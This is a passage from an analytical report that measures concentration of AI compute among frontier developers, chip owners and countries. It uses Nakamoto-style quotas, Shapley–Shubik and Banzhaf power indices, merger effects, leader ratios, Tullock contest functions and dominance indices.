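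Anyone can check this measure by adding up a few numbers, and unlike the Herfindahl index, it deals with coalitions directly. But it ignores everyone outside the majority, as Ju and colleagues point out. The measure for the five developers would still be two if a single rival held the other 46%, or if forty-six rivals held 1% each. They also warn that the measure assumes a threshold at which a coalition gains control of the system. Blockchains often have such a threshold, but many other systems do not.

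### Objections to a fixed quota for AI

A developer with better algorithms can do more with less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them could complete such a run in about a month. Those 100,000 chips make up half a percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

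A party that far below any plausible quota could therefore train a model close to the best available, if it knew how. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract attention may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more.

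A holder with a fraction *s* of the world's compute can match everyone else combined if its algorithms are (1 − s)/s times as efficient as theirs. A holder with 25%, such as Google, would need algorithms three times as efficient, and one with 10% would need them to be nine times as efficient.

But such an advantage would be hard to gain without compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, not for the final training of models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With the same labour, a developer with twice the research compute would progress 37% faster, and one with ten times as much would progress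 2.8 times as fast. These exponents are assumptions, but in any similar model the holders with the most compute also tend to find better algorithms sooner.

Some algorithms also bring larger gains to larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient, so a small developer that copied it would gain much less than a large one. Algorithmic progress thus weakens the link between compute shares and capability, but it doesn't reliably favour the party with less compute.

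The next objection is that adding two holders' shares together doesn't mean they can run their compute as one machine. Mining power is nearly additive, because every guess counts towards the same race and a pool can direct thousands of separate computers. Qubic's miners were set to fetch new instructions about every seven seconds, but coordination could still fail. Lee and Kim found eleven cases in which Qubic wasted work by mining two competing blocks of its own, and they suspect an early fault in how it handed out jobs.

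Two AI developers would find it much harder to pool their compute. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips in other companies' data centres, while Google designs its own TPUs. To train one model together, they would have to adapt their software, link distant sites and take chips away from paying customers. They would also have to trust each other with their most valuable secrets. The 54% figure is therefore an upper limit on what the pair could bring to a joint project. It is more realistic for actions each can take separately, such as refusing to rent chips to a third party or agreeing to pause training.

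A majority of compute might also be useless without the consent of someone who holds little or none. Cen and colleagues' *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* places the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML far upstream of the AI developers that depend on them, and argues that such dependencies create power.

These companies could not switch off chips that are already running, but they could stop a coalition from adding more chips, which would soon matter in a fast-growing industry. If suppliers cut off OpenAI and Google DeepMind while the other three developers tripled their compute, as the world did in 2025, the pair's share of the five developers' total would fall from 54% to 28% within a year.

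Cloud companies could act on existing chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Governments have the broadest power of this kind, since they can forbid companies on their territory from joining a coalition.

### Trying several quotas and requiring certain members

Using more than one quota meets part of the first objection. Srinivasan and Lee propose a modified version of their coefficient that lets the threshold vary between parts of a system. For example, it might take 75% of the exchanges to do serious damage, but only 51% of the miners. The Edinburgh Decentralization Index, a public dashboard on blockchains, shows the Nakamoto coefficient alongside a similar index with a 66% threshold, the Herfindahl index and entropy.

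A higher quota can allow for opponents with more efficient algorithms. A coalition with a share *q* of AI compute still outweighs the others if their algorithms are up to q/(1 − q) times as efficient as its own. A quota of two-thirds therefore allows for opponents twice as efficient, and a quota of three-quarters for opponents three times as efficient. The next table gives the size of the smallest winning coalition at each quota.

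| Quota | Efficiency advantage allowed to the others | Five developers, share of their own total | Owners, share of about 20 million H100e | Countries, by home of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 2 times | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 3 times | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The country result holds at all three quotas, because American companies own at least 78% of the chips. Counted by location, the United States has about 75%, so it may or may not meet the three-quarters quota. The results for developers and owners change each time the quota rises. Among owners, reaching two-thirds requires all five of the large American cloud and internet companies, which Epoch AI credits with 71%. Reaching three-quarters also requires CoreWeave, and the six together barely get there. The claim that three companies command AI compute therefore depends heavily on setting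 the quota at half, unlike the claim that the United States does.

Half is still a sensible starting point because it requires no guess about anyone's algorithms. Two-thirds is a reasonable second choice because it also leaves some room for errors in the shares. It would be better to multiply each holder's compute by the efficiency of its algorithms and apply a quota of half to the result, but developers keep most of their algorithms secret and outsiders can't measure their efficiency well.

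A veto requires a different change to the rule. A coalition then wins only if it reaches the quota and includes the veto holder, even if the veto holder has no compute. An analyst can model this in ordinary power-index software by giving the veto holder a weight equal to everyone else's combined and raising the quota by the same amount.

The five developers' shares add up to 100. If the US government had a veto, it would get a weight of 100, and the quota would rise from more than 50 to more than 150. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the government would win with 154, while the five developers without the government would lose with 100, as would the government alone. The smallest winning coalition would grow from two members to three. If Nvidia also had a veto, it would get a weight of 100 too, the quota would rise to more than 250, and the smallest winning coalition would have four members.

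Some vetoes apply only to particular holders. Microsoft can withhold the chips it rents to OpenAI but has no such power over SpaceXAI. A single set of weights may be unable to express such a rule, but an analyst can write the rule out and check every possible coalition against it. Twelve holders can form only 4,096 coalitions, counting the empty one, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

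Required members have to be chosen carefully, because a power index may give its highest score to a government that can block any coalition's use of compute, even though that veto doesn't enable it to train a model itself. Few vetoes are absolute. Export controls have not kept all of Nvidia's best chips out of China, and a cloud company that cut off its largest customer would lose the revenue and might face a lawsuit. For AI compute it is safest to calculate the results both with and without a partial veto, since the true position probably lies somewhere in between.

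## Calculating Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices for AI compute

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a decision required 12. Because every other member had an even number of votes, their votes could never total exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use the case to show that a member's weight can be a poor guide to its power. A holder of AI compute could likewise have a sizeable share that no coalition ever needs.

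Coalition power indices detect such cases by measuring how often a coalition needs a given holder's support to reach the quota. The two standard indices, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, differ in how this is counted. Unless stated otherwise, the quota here is more than half of the compute.

### Joining orders and coalitions

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. In their model, holders join a coalition one at a time, and the holder who brings it to the quota is pivotal. A holder's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all joining orders in which it is pivotal, which treats every order as equally likely. Each order has exactly one pivotal holder, so the indices add up to 1.

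It isn't necessary to list all the orders. Suppose that holder i turns a losing coalition of k others into a winning one. Those k holders can join before i in k! different orders (k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1). The remaining n − k − 1 holders can follow in (n − k − 1)! orders. Adding up these cases and dividing by the n! possible orders gives the index:

φᵢ = Σ k!(n − k − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every coalition of other holders that loses without i and wins with i.

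The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order of joining. It takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who began writing about weighted voting in 1965. To calculate it, list the winning coalitions and find the critical members of each, meaning those whose departure would make it lose. If ηᵢ is the number of coalitions in which i is critical, the index is i's share of all such cases:

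βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The absolute Banzhaf index, ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, divides ηᵢ by the number of coalitions the other holders can form. It is the probability that i's decision settles the outcome if each of the others joins independently with probability 1/2, which makes all coalitions equally likely.

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace Banzhaf's idea to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist whose work on voting most later researchers overlooked for decades. Penrose reasoned that a more powerful voter should be on the winning side more often. Even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time by chance, so Penrose measured the excess over one half. The absolute Banzhaf index is twice this excess, or 2r − 1, where r is the probability of being on the winning side.

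The two indices weight coalitions of different sizes differently. With five holders, the Shapley–Shubik formula gives a weight of 1/20 to each case where a holder joins one or three others, and 1/30 to each case where it joins two. The absolute Banzhaf index gives every case a weight of 1/16. *Dimensions of Power* interprets such weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant.

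A result Philip Straffin published in 1977 makes the assumptions easier to compare. If all holders join with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a holder's chance of making the difference is its Shapley–Shubik index. If p is always one half, that chance is its absolute Banzhaf index. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore suits a world in which common events, such as a serious accident, make every developer more willing to cooperate. Felsenthal and Machover object that the holders in Straffin's version act like clones, an extra assumption about their behaviour.

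The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices rank holders in the same order, with the same ties, when a single list of shares and a single quota decide who wins. The rankings can differ under more complicated rules. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, found a rare example in the EU Council, where a decision needs the support of 55% of the member states with 65% of the population.

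### A share of the prize or influence over the outcome

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different kinds of power, although researchers treated them for decades as rival measures of the same thing. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates what they call P-power, a holder's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides among its members. The Banzhaf index measures I-power, a holder's influence over whether something happens.

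An agreement to pause AI training is a question of influence, because it would affect everyone, including developers that opposed it, and its supporters would have nothing to divide. A venture that kept the most advanced AI for its members would be closer to a prize, since the members would have to bargain over access and control. Shapley saw power in general as a prize and described acquiring it as the payoff.

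The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that groups usually decide whether to take an action, and that the winners can't divide the consequences among themselves as they like. Felsenthal and Machover add that nobody has a convincing general theory of how more than two parties bargain. Shapley instead stated conditions that a reasonable theory should meet and proved that only one formula met them. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that those conditions are compelling, and suggest that researchers may eventually have to reject the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of voting power.

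Another difficulty with the prize reading is that, for compute, the prize isn't fixed. A coalition of all five frontier developers would have almost twice the compute of a coalition of just OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But decisive advantage is still more like a prize than an ordinary vote is, because its holder can exclude everyone else. It seems sensible to calculate both indices and say which reading fits the danger in question.

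Only the absolute Banzhaf index reflects how hard it is to pass a decision. If all five developers had to agree, each would have a Shapley–Shubik index and a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.20, the same as five equal developers under majority rule. The absolute index would be 1/16 under unanimity, because a developer's decision matters only if the other four have all agreed, compared with 6/16 under majority rule among five equals. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against using the normalised index to compare a holder's power under different rules.

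### The five frontier developers

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five developers used 6.127 million H100e between them in December 2025, so a winning coalition needs more than 3.063 million.

The only pair that wins is OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a combined 3.326 million. If a pair loses, the other three developers have a majority, so every trio wins except Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which have 2.801 million between them. All groups of four win, and so do all five together. In the next table, the "larger" developers are OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the "smaller" ones are the other three.

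| Winning coalition | How many there are | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Both larger developers | 1 | Both |
| Both larger developers and one smaller | 3 | The two larger ones |
| One larger developer and two smaller | 6 | All three |
| One larger developer and all three smaller | 2 | The larger one |
| Both larger developers and two smaller | 3 | None |
| All five | 1 | None |

OpenAI is critical in eight of these coalitions: once with Google DeepMind alone, three times with Google DeepMind and one smaller developer, three times with two smaller developers, and once with all three. Google DeepMind is also critical in eight. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are each critical in four, because a smaller developer is critical only with exactly one larger and one smaller partner, and it has two choices for each partner. These counts sum to 28, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 8/28, or 2/7,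 for each larger developer and 4/28, or 1/7, for each smaller one.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, OpenAI is pivotal in 36 of the 120 joining orders. It joins second, after Google DeepMind, in 6 of these; third, after any two of the others, in 24; and fourth, after all three smaller developers, in 6. Anthropic can be pivotal only in third place, after one larger and one smaller developer. There are four such pairs, each pair can join in two orders, and the remaining two developers can follow in two orders, so Anthropic is pivotal in 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders.

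| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.50 |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | 19% | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.25 |

The absolute figures are easier to interpret as a vote. Suppose each developer supports or opposes a proposal at random, and the side with more compute wins. OpenAI would be on the winning side in 24 of the 32 possible splits, Anthropic and SpaceXAI in 20 each, and a developer with no compute in 16.

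Anthropic has almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI but the same power on every index. Swapping one for the other in any coalition would not change whether it has a majority. A developer seeking allies for a majority therefore has no reason to prefer Anthropic for its compute, though it may well prefer Anthropic's models or staff. In a race the difference would matter, because Anthropic could run about twice as many experiments. The indices measure what each developer's compute contributes to forming a majority coalition, and such coalitions are only one of the worries about decisive advantage.

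### Why a merger can reduce power

If Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI merged, the new company would have 46% of the five developers' compute, more than OpenAI's 28%, and the HHI would rise from about 2,220 to about 3,570. But the merged developers' joint Shapley–Shubik power would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. With holdings of 46, 28 and 26%, any two of the three remaining companies would have a majority, so each would be pivotal in a third of the orders.

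Before the merger, the pivotal developer is usually the third of five to join. One of the three smaller developers joins third in 72 of the 120 possible orders. In 12 of these it is not pivotal because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have a majority, and in another 12 it is not pivotal because the three smaller developers have joined first and still lack a majority. A smaller developer is therefore pivotal in the other 48 orders, or 40% of the total. After the merger, the smaller developers count as one of three members instead of three of five, and they are pivotal only when they join second.

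The reason is that the bloc has more compute than it needs to form a majority with either OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If only Meta and SpaceXAI merged, their combined 26% would be enough to do this. Their joint power would rise from 0.27 to 0.33, while Anthropic's would fall to zero because no coalition would need its 19%, just as nobody needed Luxembourg's vote. The same happens if any other two of the smaller developers merge without the third. When the third joins, it gives the bloc more compute but no new way to reach a majority, and it loses its separate bargaining position.

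This looks paradoxical only if power is a share of a prize. On the absolute Banzhaf index, the merged company would settle the outcome half the time, compared with a quarter for each of its three members before. It would be wrong to add the members' indices to get 0.75 and conclude that they had lost power, because those indices assume that members act independently, and a bloc's members don't. Felsenthal and Machover make this point with the 1958 Council of Ministers, in which the absolute indices of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, although the three countries would have scored 0.75 as a single bloc.

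If the merged developers set their common position by majority vote, with one vote each, each member would decide that vote half the time. The bloc would decide the outcome half the time, so each member's influence would still be a quarter. *Dimensions of Power* also cautions that grouping players creates a different game, so scores under different groupings are not directly comparable.

A real merger would also let the company combine its researchers and secrets, and perhaps use much of its 2.8 million H100e for a single project. Someone worried about a runaway leader would have good reason to be alarmed by the merger, despite the lower power score.

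### One large owner among many small ones

Owners of AI compute range from Google down to companies with a few hundred chips, and listing all of them is impossible. The theory of large games deals with such cases by letting the small holders become ever smaller and more numerous. In *Values of Large Games, I*, Shapiro and Shapley proved that the large holders' Shapley–Shubik scores approach a limit as this happens.

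For one large holder with a share w below one half, the limit is w/(1 − w). To see why, suppose the large holder joins after a fraction t of the small ones, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The small holders have then brought in t(1 − w) of the compute. The large holder is pivotal if this amount is less than half and w makes up the difference. This happens when t is between (½ − w)/(1 − w) and ½/(1 − w), a range of length w/(1 − w). A holder with 25% is pivotal if it joins after between one-third and two-thirds of the others, so it has a third of the power.

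The Banzhaf index behaves very differently. If countless small holders toss coins, almost exactly half of their compute ends up on each side. The large holder then tips the balance nearly every time, and its index approaches 1 however small its share, so long as that share stays fixed as the others shrink. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated both indices for a holder with 20% facing different numbers of equal small holders:

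| Number of small holders | Large holder's normalised Banzhaf index | Large holder's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.7% | 25.5% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 97.7% | 24.9% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 24.9% |

Petróczy recommends the Banzhaf index for bodies of this kind, citing evidence from companies in which a few large shareholders face many small ones. For compute, the index's limiting value depends on the fragile assumption that each small holder decides whether to join a coalition by tossing a coin. Suppose the quota is two-thirds and the large holder has 25%. The small holders then contribute about 37.5%, and adding the large holder brings the total to only 62.5%. The large holder therefore almost never makes the difference, and its absolute Banzhaf index approaches zero. Its Shapley–Shubik index stays at one-third for any quota between 25% and 75%.

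Google does own about 25% of the world's AI compute, but it is one of five large owners that hold 71% in Epoch AI's estimates. *Values of Large Games II* extends the theory to a few major players and an "ocean" of insignificant ones. The calculation is similar, except that each of the other major players has also joined by time t with probability t, and every combination of them needs a separate term. Treating the owners of the remaining 29% as an ocean gives these results:

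| Owner | Share of compute | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Amazon | 12% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 12% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Oracle | 6% | 0.06 | 0 |
| All smaller owners together | 29% | 0.27 | 0 |

On the Shapley–Shubik index, power is roughly proportional to compute, and Google has only slightly more than its share. On the Banzhaf index, the small owners cancel out, which leaves the five large companies to decide by a majority of their own compute. Google can reach that majority with any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and only those three together can block it, so Oracle never changes the outcome.

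The Banzhaf column exaggerates because the smaller owners are not an ocean of tiny players. Google and Amazon together exceed half of the five companies' compute by less than 0.2 million H100e, so CoreWeave, with 0.85 million, could easily reverse that result. The Shapley–Shubik column is safer for a table with many small owners because it is less sensitive to such details and allows for events that push many of those owners in the same direction, such as a new export rule.

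### Methods for longer tables

If an analyst lists the owners individually, there are soon too many cases to check by hand. Twenty owners can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but form only about a million coalitions, which a computer can check quickly. With a hundred owners, there are too many coalitions even to list. Computing either index exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every possible table of shares. Several methods are fast if the shares are whole numbers of moderate size, such as holdings measured in thousands of H100e.

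One is to use a generating function, a polynomial that keeps track of the coalitions. For Anthropic's Banzhaf count, take the other four developers' rounded shares of 28, 26, 16 and 10 and multiply out:

(1 + x²⁸)(1 + x²⁶)(1 + x¹⁶)(1 + x¹⁰)

Each term in the result stands for one or more coalitions, and its exponent is the combined share of each coalition's members. The rounded shares of all five developers add up to 99, so a majority requires 50. Anthropic has 19, so it is critical when the other members of its coalition have between 31 and 49 in total. The exponents in that range are 36, 38, 42 and 44, each from one coalition, which gives the four cases found earlier. Adding a second variable to count members extends the method to the Shapley–Shubik index.

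Dynamic programming builds the same counts by adding one holder at a time. For n holders and a quota of q units, the best such methods take a number of steps proportional to nq for all the Banzhaf scores and n²q for all the Shapley–Shubik scores. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduce these to about n + q log q and nq log q by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform. They divide the Banzhaf count by 2ⁿ instead of the usual 2ⁿ⁻¹, so their absolute Banzhaf scores are half those given here, but the normalised scores are the same.

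Petróczy handled the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund with power-bdd, a Python package that stores the game as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no choices. The remaining option is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws random joining orders and counts how often each holder is pivotal. With 100,000 orders, the standard error for a true score of 0.30 is about 0.0014. This is much smaller than the uncertainty in the compute estimates, so sampling is accurate enough for most purposes.

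### Scores above one half

A holder with more than half of the compute is pivotal in every joining order, because any coalition loses without it and wins with it. It therefore scores 1 on both indices, whether it has 51% or 95% of the compute, and everyone else scores 0.

In the country table, the United States scores 1 and China scores 0 because American companies own at least 78% of the world's AI compute. Because of this saturation, neither score would change if the American share fell to 51%. The decline would show in the HHI and in the share itself, but the indices cannot show that a majority is shrinking.

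When a country holds less than half of the compute, its score depends on how the rest is divided. A country with 49% would score 0 against a single rival with 51%, and one-third against two rivals with 30% and 21%. Against countless small rivals, its Shapley–Shubik index would be 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, so losing a majority would make little difference to its power in that case. The main advantage of the indices over a simple check for a majority is that they reflect how the opposition is divided, but they do this only when no country has a majority.

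### Putting power shares into the Herfindahl formula

The review *Power and Control in Complex Networks* places power indices and concentration measures in separate families. It associates the first with being decisive and the second with how unequally control is distributed. Caulier and Dumont combine them. They take the formula for the effective number of parties and replace each party's share of seats with its normalised Banzhaf index:

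Effective number of relevant parties = 1 / (β₁² + β₂² + … + βₙ²)

If one party has a majority, its β is 1 and every other party's is 0, so the result is exactly 1. This removes the flaw they criticised in the ordinary effective number.

Caulier and Dumont test the formula on ten examples compiled by Taagepera, all with an effective number of about 3. Their index is 1 for each of the three with a majority party. It also separates two examples in which the largest party has 48%. In one, the other parties have 23, 21 and 8%. The largest party needs one of them to win, and the three can win together without it, so the index is about 3. In the other, the remaining parties are one with 32% and twenty with 1% each. The largest party can win with any three of the 1% parties, while the 32% party would need nineteen of them, and the index is 1.004. The effective number and the largest share are nearly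 the same in both examples, so reporting the two together would not show the difference.

For the five frontier developers, the squared Banzhaf shares sum to 11/49, which gives an effective number of 4.45. The ordinary effective number is 4.51, so using Banzhaf shares adds little here. It would make a large difference for countries, where it gives an effective number of exactly 1. With an American share of 78%, the ordinary effective number is at most about 1.6, which suggests a dominant holder but doesn't show that the other countries combined can't outvote it.

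The drawback is that the index jumps when one holder passes 50%. It is 3 for a division of 49, 26 and 25%, but 1 for a division of 51, 25 and 24%. Caulier and Dumont regard this as a strength, citing the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, who held that majority rule creates an all-or-nothing threshold that continuous measures miss. Their argument is convincing for a parliament, which has such a rule. But a holder of compute gains little from two extra percentage points, and estimates of compute shares are rarely accurate enough to distinguish 49% from 51%.

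The index also doesn't show how much of a cushion a majority party has against losses, a feature of the ordinary effective number that Taagepera had defended. Caulier and Dumont answered that their index describes the balance of power between elections, not over the longer run. They also conceded that the ordinary number can describe party systems more fully, because it reflects the size of the opposition to a majority party.

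Taagepera's point matters even more for compute, which has no fixed terms of office. A holder with a share s keeps its majority until the growth factor of its rivals' combined compute reaches s/(1 − s) times its own. This ratio is 1.04 for a holder with 51%, about 3.5 for one with 78% and 19 for one with 95%. If the holder stopped building and its rivals tripled their compute every year, as the world did in 2025, they would catch up in about two weeks, 14 months and 32 months. All three holders score 1 on both power indices and on Caulier and Dumont's measure, but the largest share shows each holder's margin directly, without squaring any shares.

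## Measuring the leader's gap over the runner-up

Both power indices give any majority holder a score of 1, so they can't show how far ahead that holder is. The simplest measure of a lead is the leader ratio, the largest holder's compute divided by the second largest holder's. OpenAI's ratio over Google DeepMind is 1.10, based on the compute each used in December 2025. By location, the United States has 75% of compute and China has 15%, which gives a ratio of 5.

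The alternative is to subtract the runner-up's share from the leader's. OpenAI's lead is then 2.6 percentage points of the five frontier developers' compute, and the American lead is 60 points.

The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the total. OpenAI's lead of 2.6 points shrinks to one point if the total is all the compute operating worldwide, but the ratio stays at 1.10. But a leader with 2% of the world's compute and a runner-up with 1%, neither of which could command anything, have a ratio of 2, which is larger than Google's 1.46 over Microsoft among chip owners. It is therefore best to report the ratio with the leader's share.

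Neither measure reflects the holders below second place. To include them, an analyst can divide the leader's share, s₁, by everyone else's combined share, 1 − s₁. This gives 3 for the United States and 0.4 for OpenAI among the five developers.

Both measures also depend on which companies are counted as a single holder. If Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI merged, the new company would lead OpenAI by a ratio of 1.61, even though their joint Shapley–Shubik power would fall.

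A ratio close to 1 may not show who leads. If the errors in Epoch AI's two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of OpenAI's estimate to Google DeepMind's runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.9.

### Converting a ratio into time

A ratio is easier to interpret as a length of time. If the follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, it will be C₂ × gᵗ after t years, where C₂ is its present compute. Setting this equal to the leader's present compute, C₁, and taking logarithms gives:

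t = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(g)

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025. At that pace, a ratio of 1.10 is a lead of about 25 days. The world's total stock tripled in 2025, so a ratio of 5 is a lead of about a year and a half at that pace. The American lead is longer if chips count towards their owner's home country. The United States then has at least 78% and China 5 to 9%, which puts China at least two to two and a half years behind.

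These figures are the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Catching up takes longer because the leader keeps building. If both grow at the same rate, the lag stays the same, so the follower catches up only if it grows faster. The time this takes is ln(C₁/C₂) / ln(g₂/g₁), where g₁ and g₂ are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower. If China's compute quadrupled every year while America's tripled, China would draw level after 5.6 years.

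The conversion also assumes steady growth. If growth slowed to 50% a year, a ratio of 5 would equal a lead of four years instead of a year and a half. A single developer's compute doesn't grow steadily anyway, because it arrives one data centre or one contract at a time. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is 160,000 H100e, about half the capacity that Anthropic agreed to rent at Colossus 1. A deal the size of Anthropic's could immediately put Google DeepMind ahead, so the 25 days mean little more than that the two are roughly level.

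More efficient algorithms could also make up for a lag in compute. Google DeepMind's algorithms would have to be 10% more efficient than OpenAI's, and China's five times as efficient as America's.

### From a lead to the odds of winning

Whether a lead of 25 days or a year and a half is decisive depends on how closely the outcome follows from the resources on each side. Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its probability of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one in a 1980 paper on lobbying for government favours. Jack Hirshleifer later used it to analyse war and compared it with its main rival. For two contestants with compute C₁ and C₂, Tullock's formula is:

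p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

The odds of the leader winning, p₁/p₂, are therefore the leader ratio raised to the power m. If m is 0, each side has an even chance, however much compute it has. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined compute. As m grows, the side with more compute becomes almost certain to win.

| Leader and runner-up | Ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
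|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by use | 1.10 | 51% | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| Google and Microsoft, by ownership | 1.46 | 55% | 59% | 68% | 87% |
| United States and China, by location | 5 | 69% | 83% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The percentages are the leader's chance of winning. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, which requires m to be ln(9)/ln(ratio). This is 1.4 for the United States, 5.8 for Google and about 23 for OpenAI. A 10% lead therefore barely improves the leader's chances unless the contest is extremely sensitive to compute, while a fivefold lead improves them greatly even if luck plays a large part.

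Nobody knows what m is for AI. To estimate it, researchers would need many contests in which they knew each side's compute and who won, but a struggle for decisive advantage might happen only once. The value of m may also differ between kinds of contest, such as a race to release the best model and an open conflict between two states.

People disagree about runaway leaders partly because they disagree about m. Those who expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that any gap can only grow, in effect expect a very high m, while those who think a party slightly behind could still defend itself expect a low one. A contest decided over many separate rounds has a higher m, because small advantages add up. A side with a 52.4% chance in each of 101 independent rounds has about a 68% chance of winning most of them. If the follower can copy the leader's methods or steal its models, compute matters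 less and m is lower.

Hirshleifer's alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of the ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

The constant k plays a similar role to m. The two forms give different results when all companies increase their compute. Suppose k is set so that OpenAI's lead of 160,000 H100e gives it a 52% chance against Google DeepMind. If both companies quadruple their compute, the ratio is still 1.10, and the ratio form still gives OpenAI 52%. But the difference grows to 640,000 H100e, so the difference form gives OpenAI 60%. If both quadruple their compute again, the difference form gives OpenAI 82%.

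Under the ratio form, a side with no compute is certain to lose to a side with any at all, while under the difference form it keeps some chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought the difference form suited wars in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor or the winner grows tired. A state with few AI chips but a strong conventional military might also keep some chance against a state with more compute.

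The ratio form seems more natural for a race to build better AI. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's capability, the gap in capability depends only on the ratio of compute. If the odds of winning depend on that gap, they also depend only on the ratio, as in Tullock's formula. The difference form might fit a direct clash better, if the two sides' AI systems mostly kept each other occupied and the outcome depended on the surplus.

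Both forms assume that one contestant will gain a decisive advantage, and they divide the chance of gaining it among the contestants. They don't measure how likely it is that anyone will gain one.

### Three dominance measures

Industrial economists have developed indices that respond to the leader's position and don't require estimating who would win a contest. *Medidas de concentración y estabilidad de mercado. Una aplicación para Excel* (Lis-Gutiérrez, 2013) collects several of these for Colombia's competition authority, including three that deal with dominance.

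The oldest is John Kwoka's, from 1977. It lists the holders from largest to smallest and adds up the squared gaps between neighbours:

K = (s₁ − s₂)² + (s₂ − s₃)² + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ)²

The result is 0 if all holders have equal shares and approaches 1 as one holder's share approaches 100%. Because the gaps are squared, one wide gap adds more to the result than several narrow gaps with the same total. If the leader has 60% and four rivals have 10% each, the result is 0.25, all of it from the gap between the leader and the rivals.

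The index counts a gap anywhere in the list equally, so it can be high even when nobody is ahead. Two tied leaders with 49% each, followed by two holders with 1% each, score 0.23, almost as much as the previous example. For the five frontier developers the index is only 0.01. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind contributes 7% of that, and most of the rest comes from the gaps between Google DeepMind and Anthropic and between Meta and SpaceXAI. The first term alone, which is the squared difference between the top two shares, is a better measure of the leader's gap.

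The dominance index comes from García Alba Iduñate (1994), in *A Size Dominance Index for Market Structure Analysis*. He was a member of Mexico's competition commission, and he objected that the HHI rises with every merger, including mergers that help small firms stand up to a large one. His index starts from each holder's contribution to the HHI:

hᵢ = sᵢ² / HHI

These contributions add up to 1, like shares, but large holders have more of the total and small holders less. The index applies the Herfindahl formula a second time, to the contributions:

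D = h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ² = (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + … + sₙ⁴) / HHI²

D equals the HHI if all holders are equal and is higher otherwise. García Alba Iduñate proves that D rises whenever the largest firm acquires another, and that D is above one half whenever the largest firm has more than half of the market. He also shows that D rises if two firms with a combined share of more than half merge.

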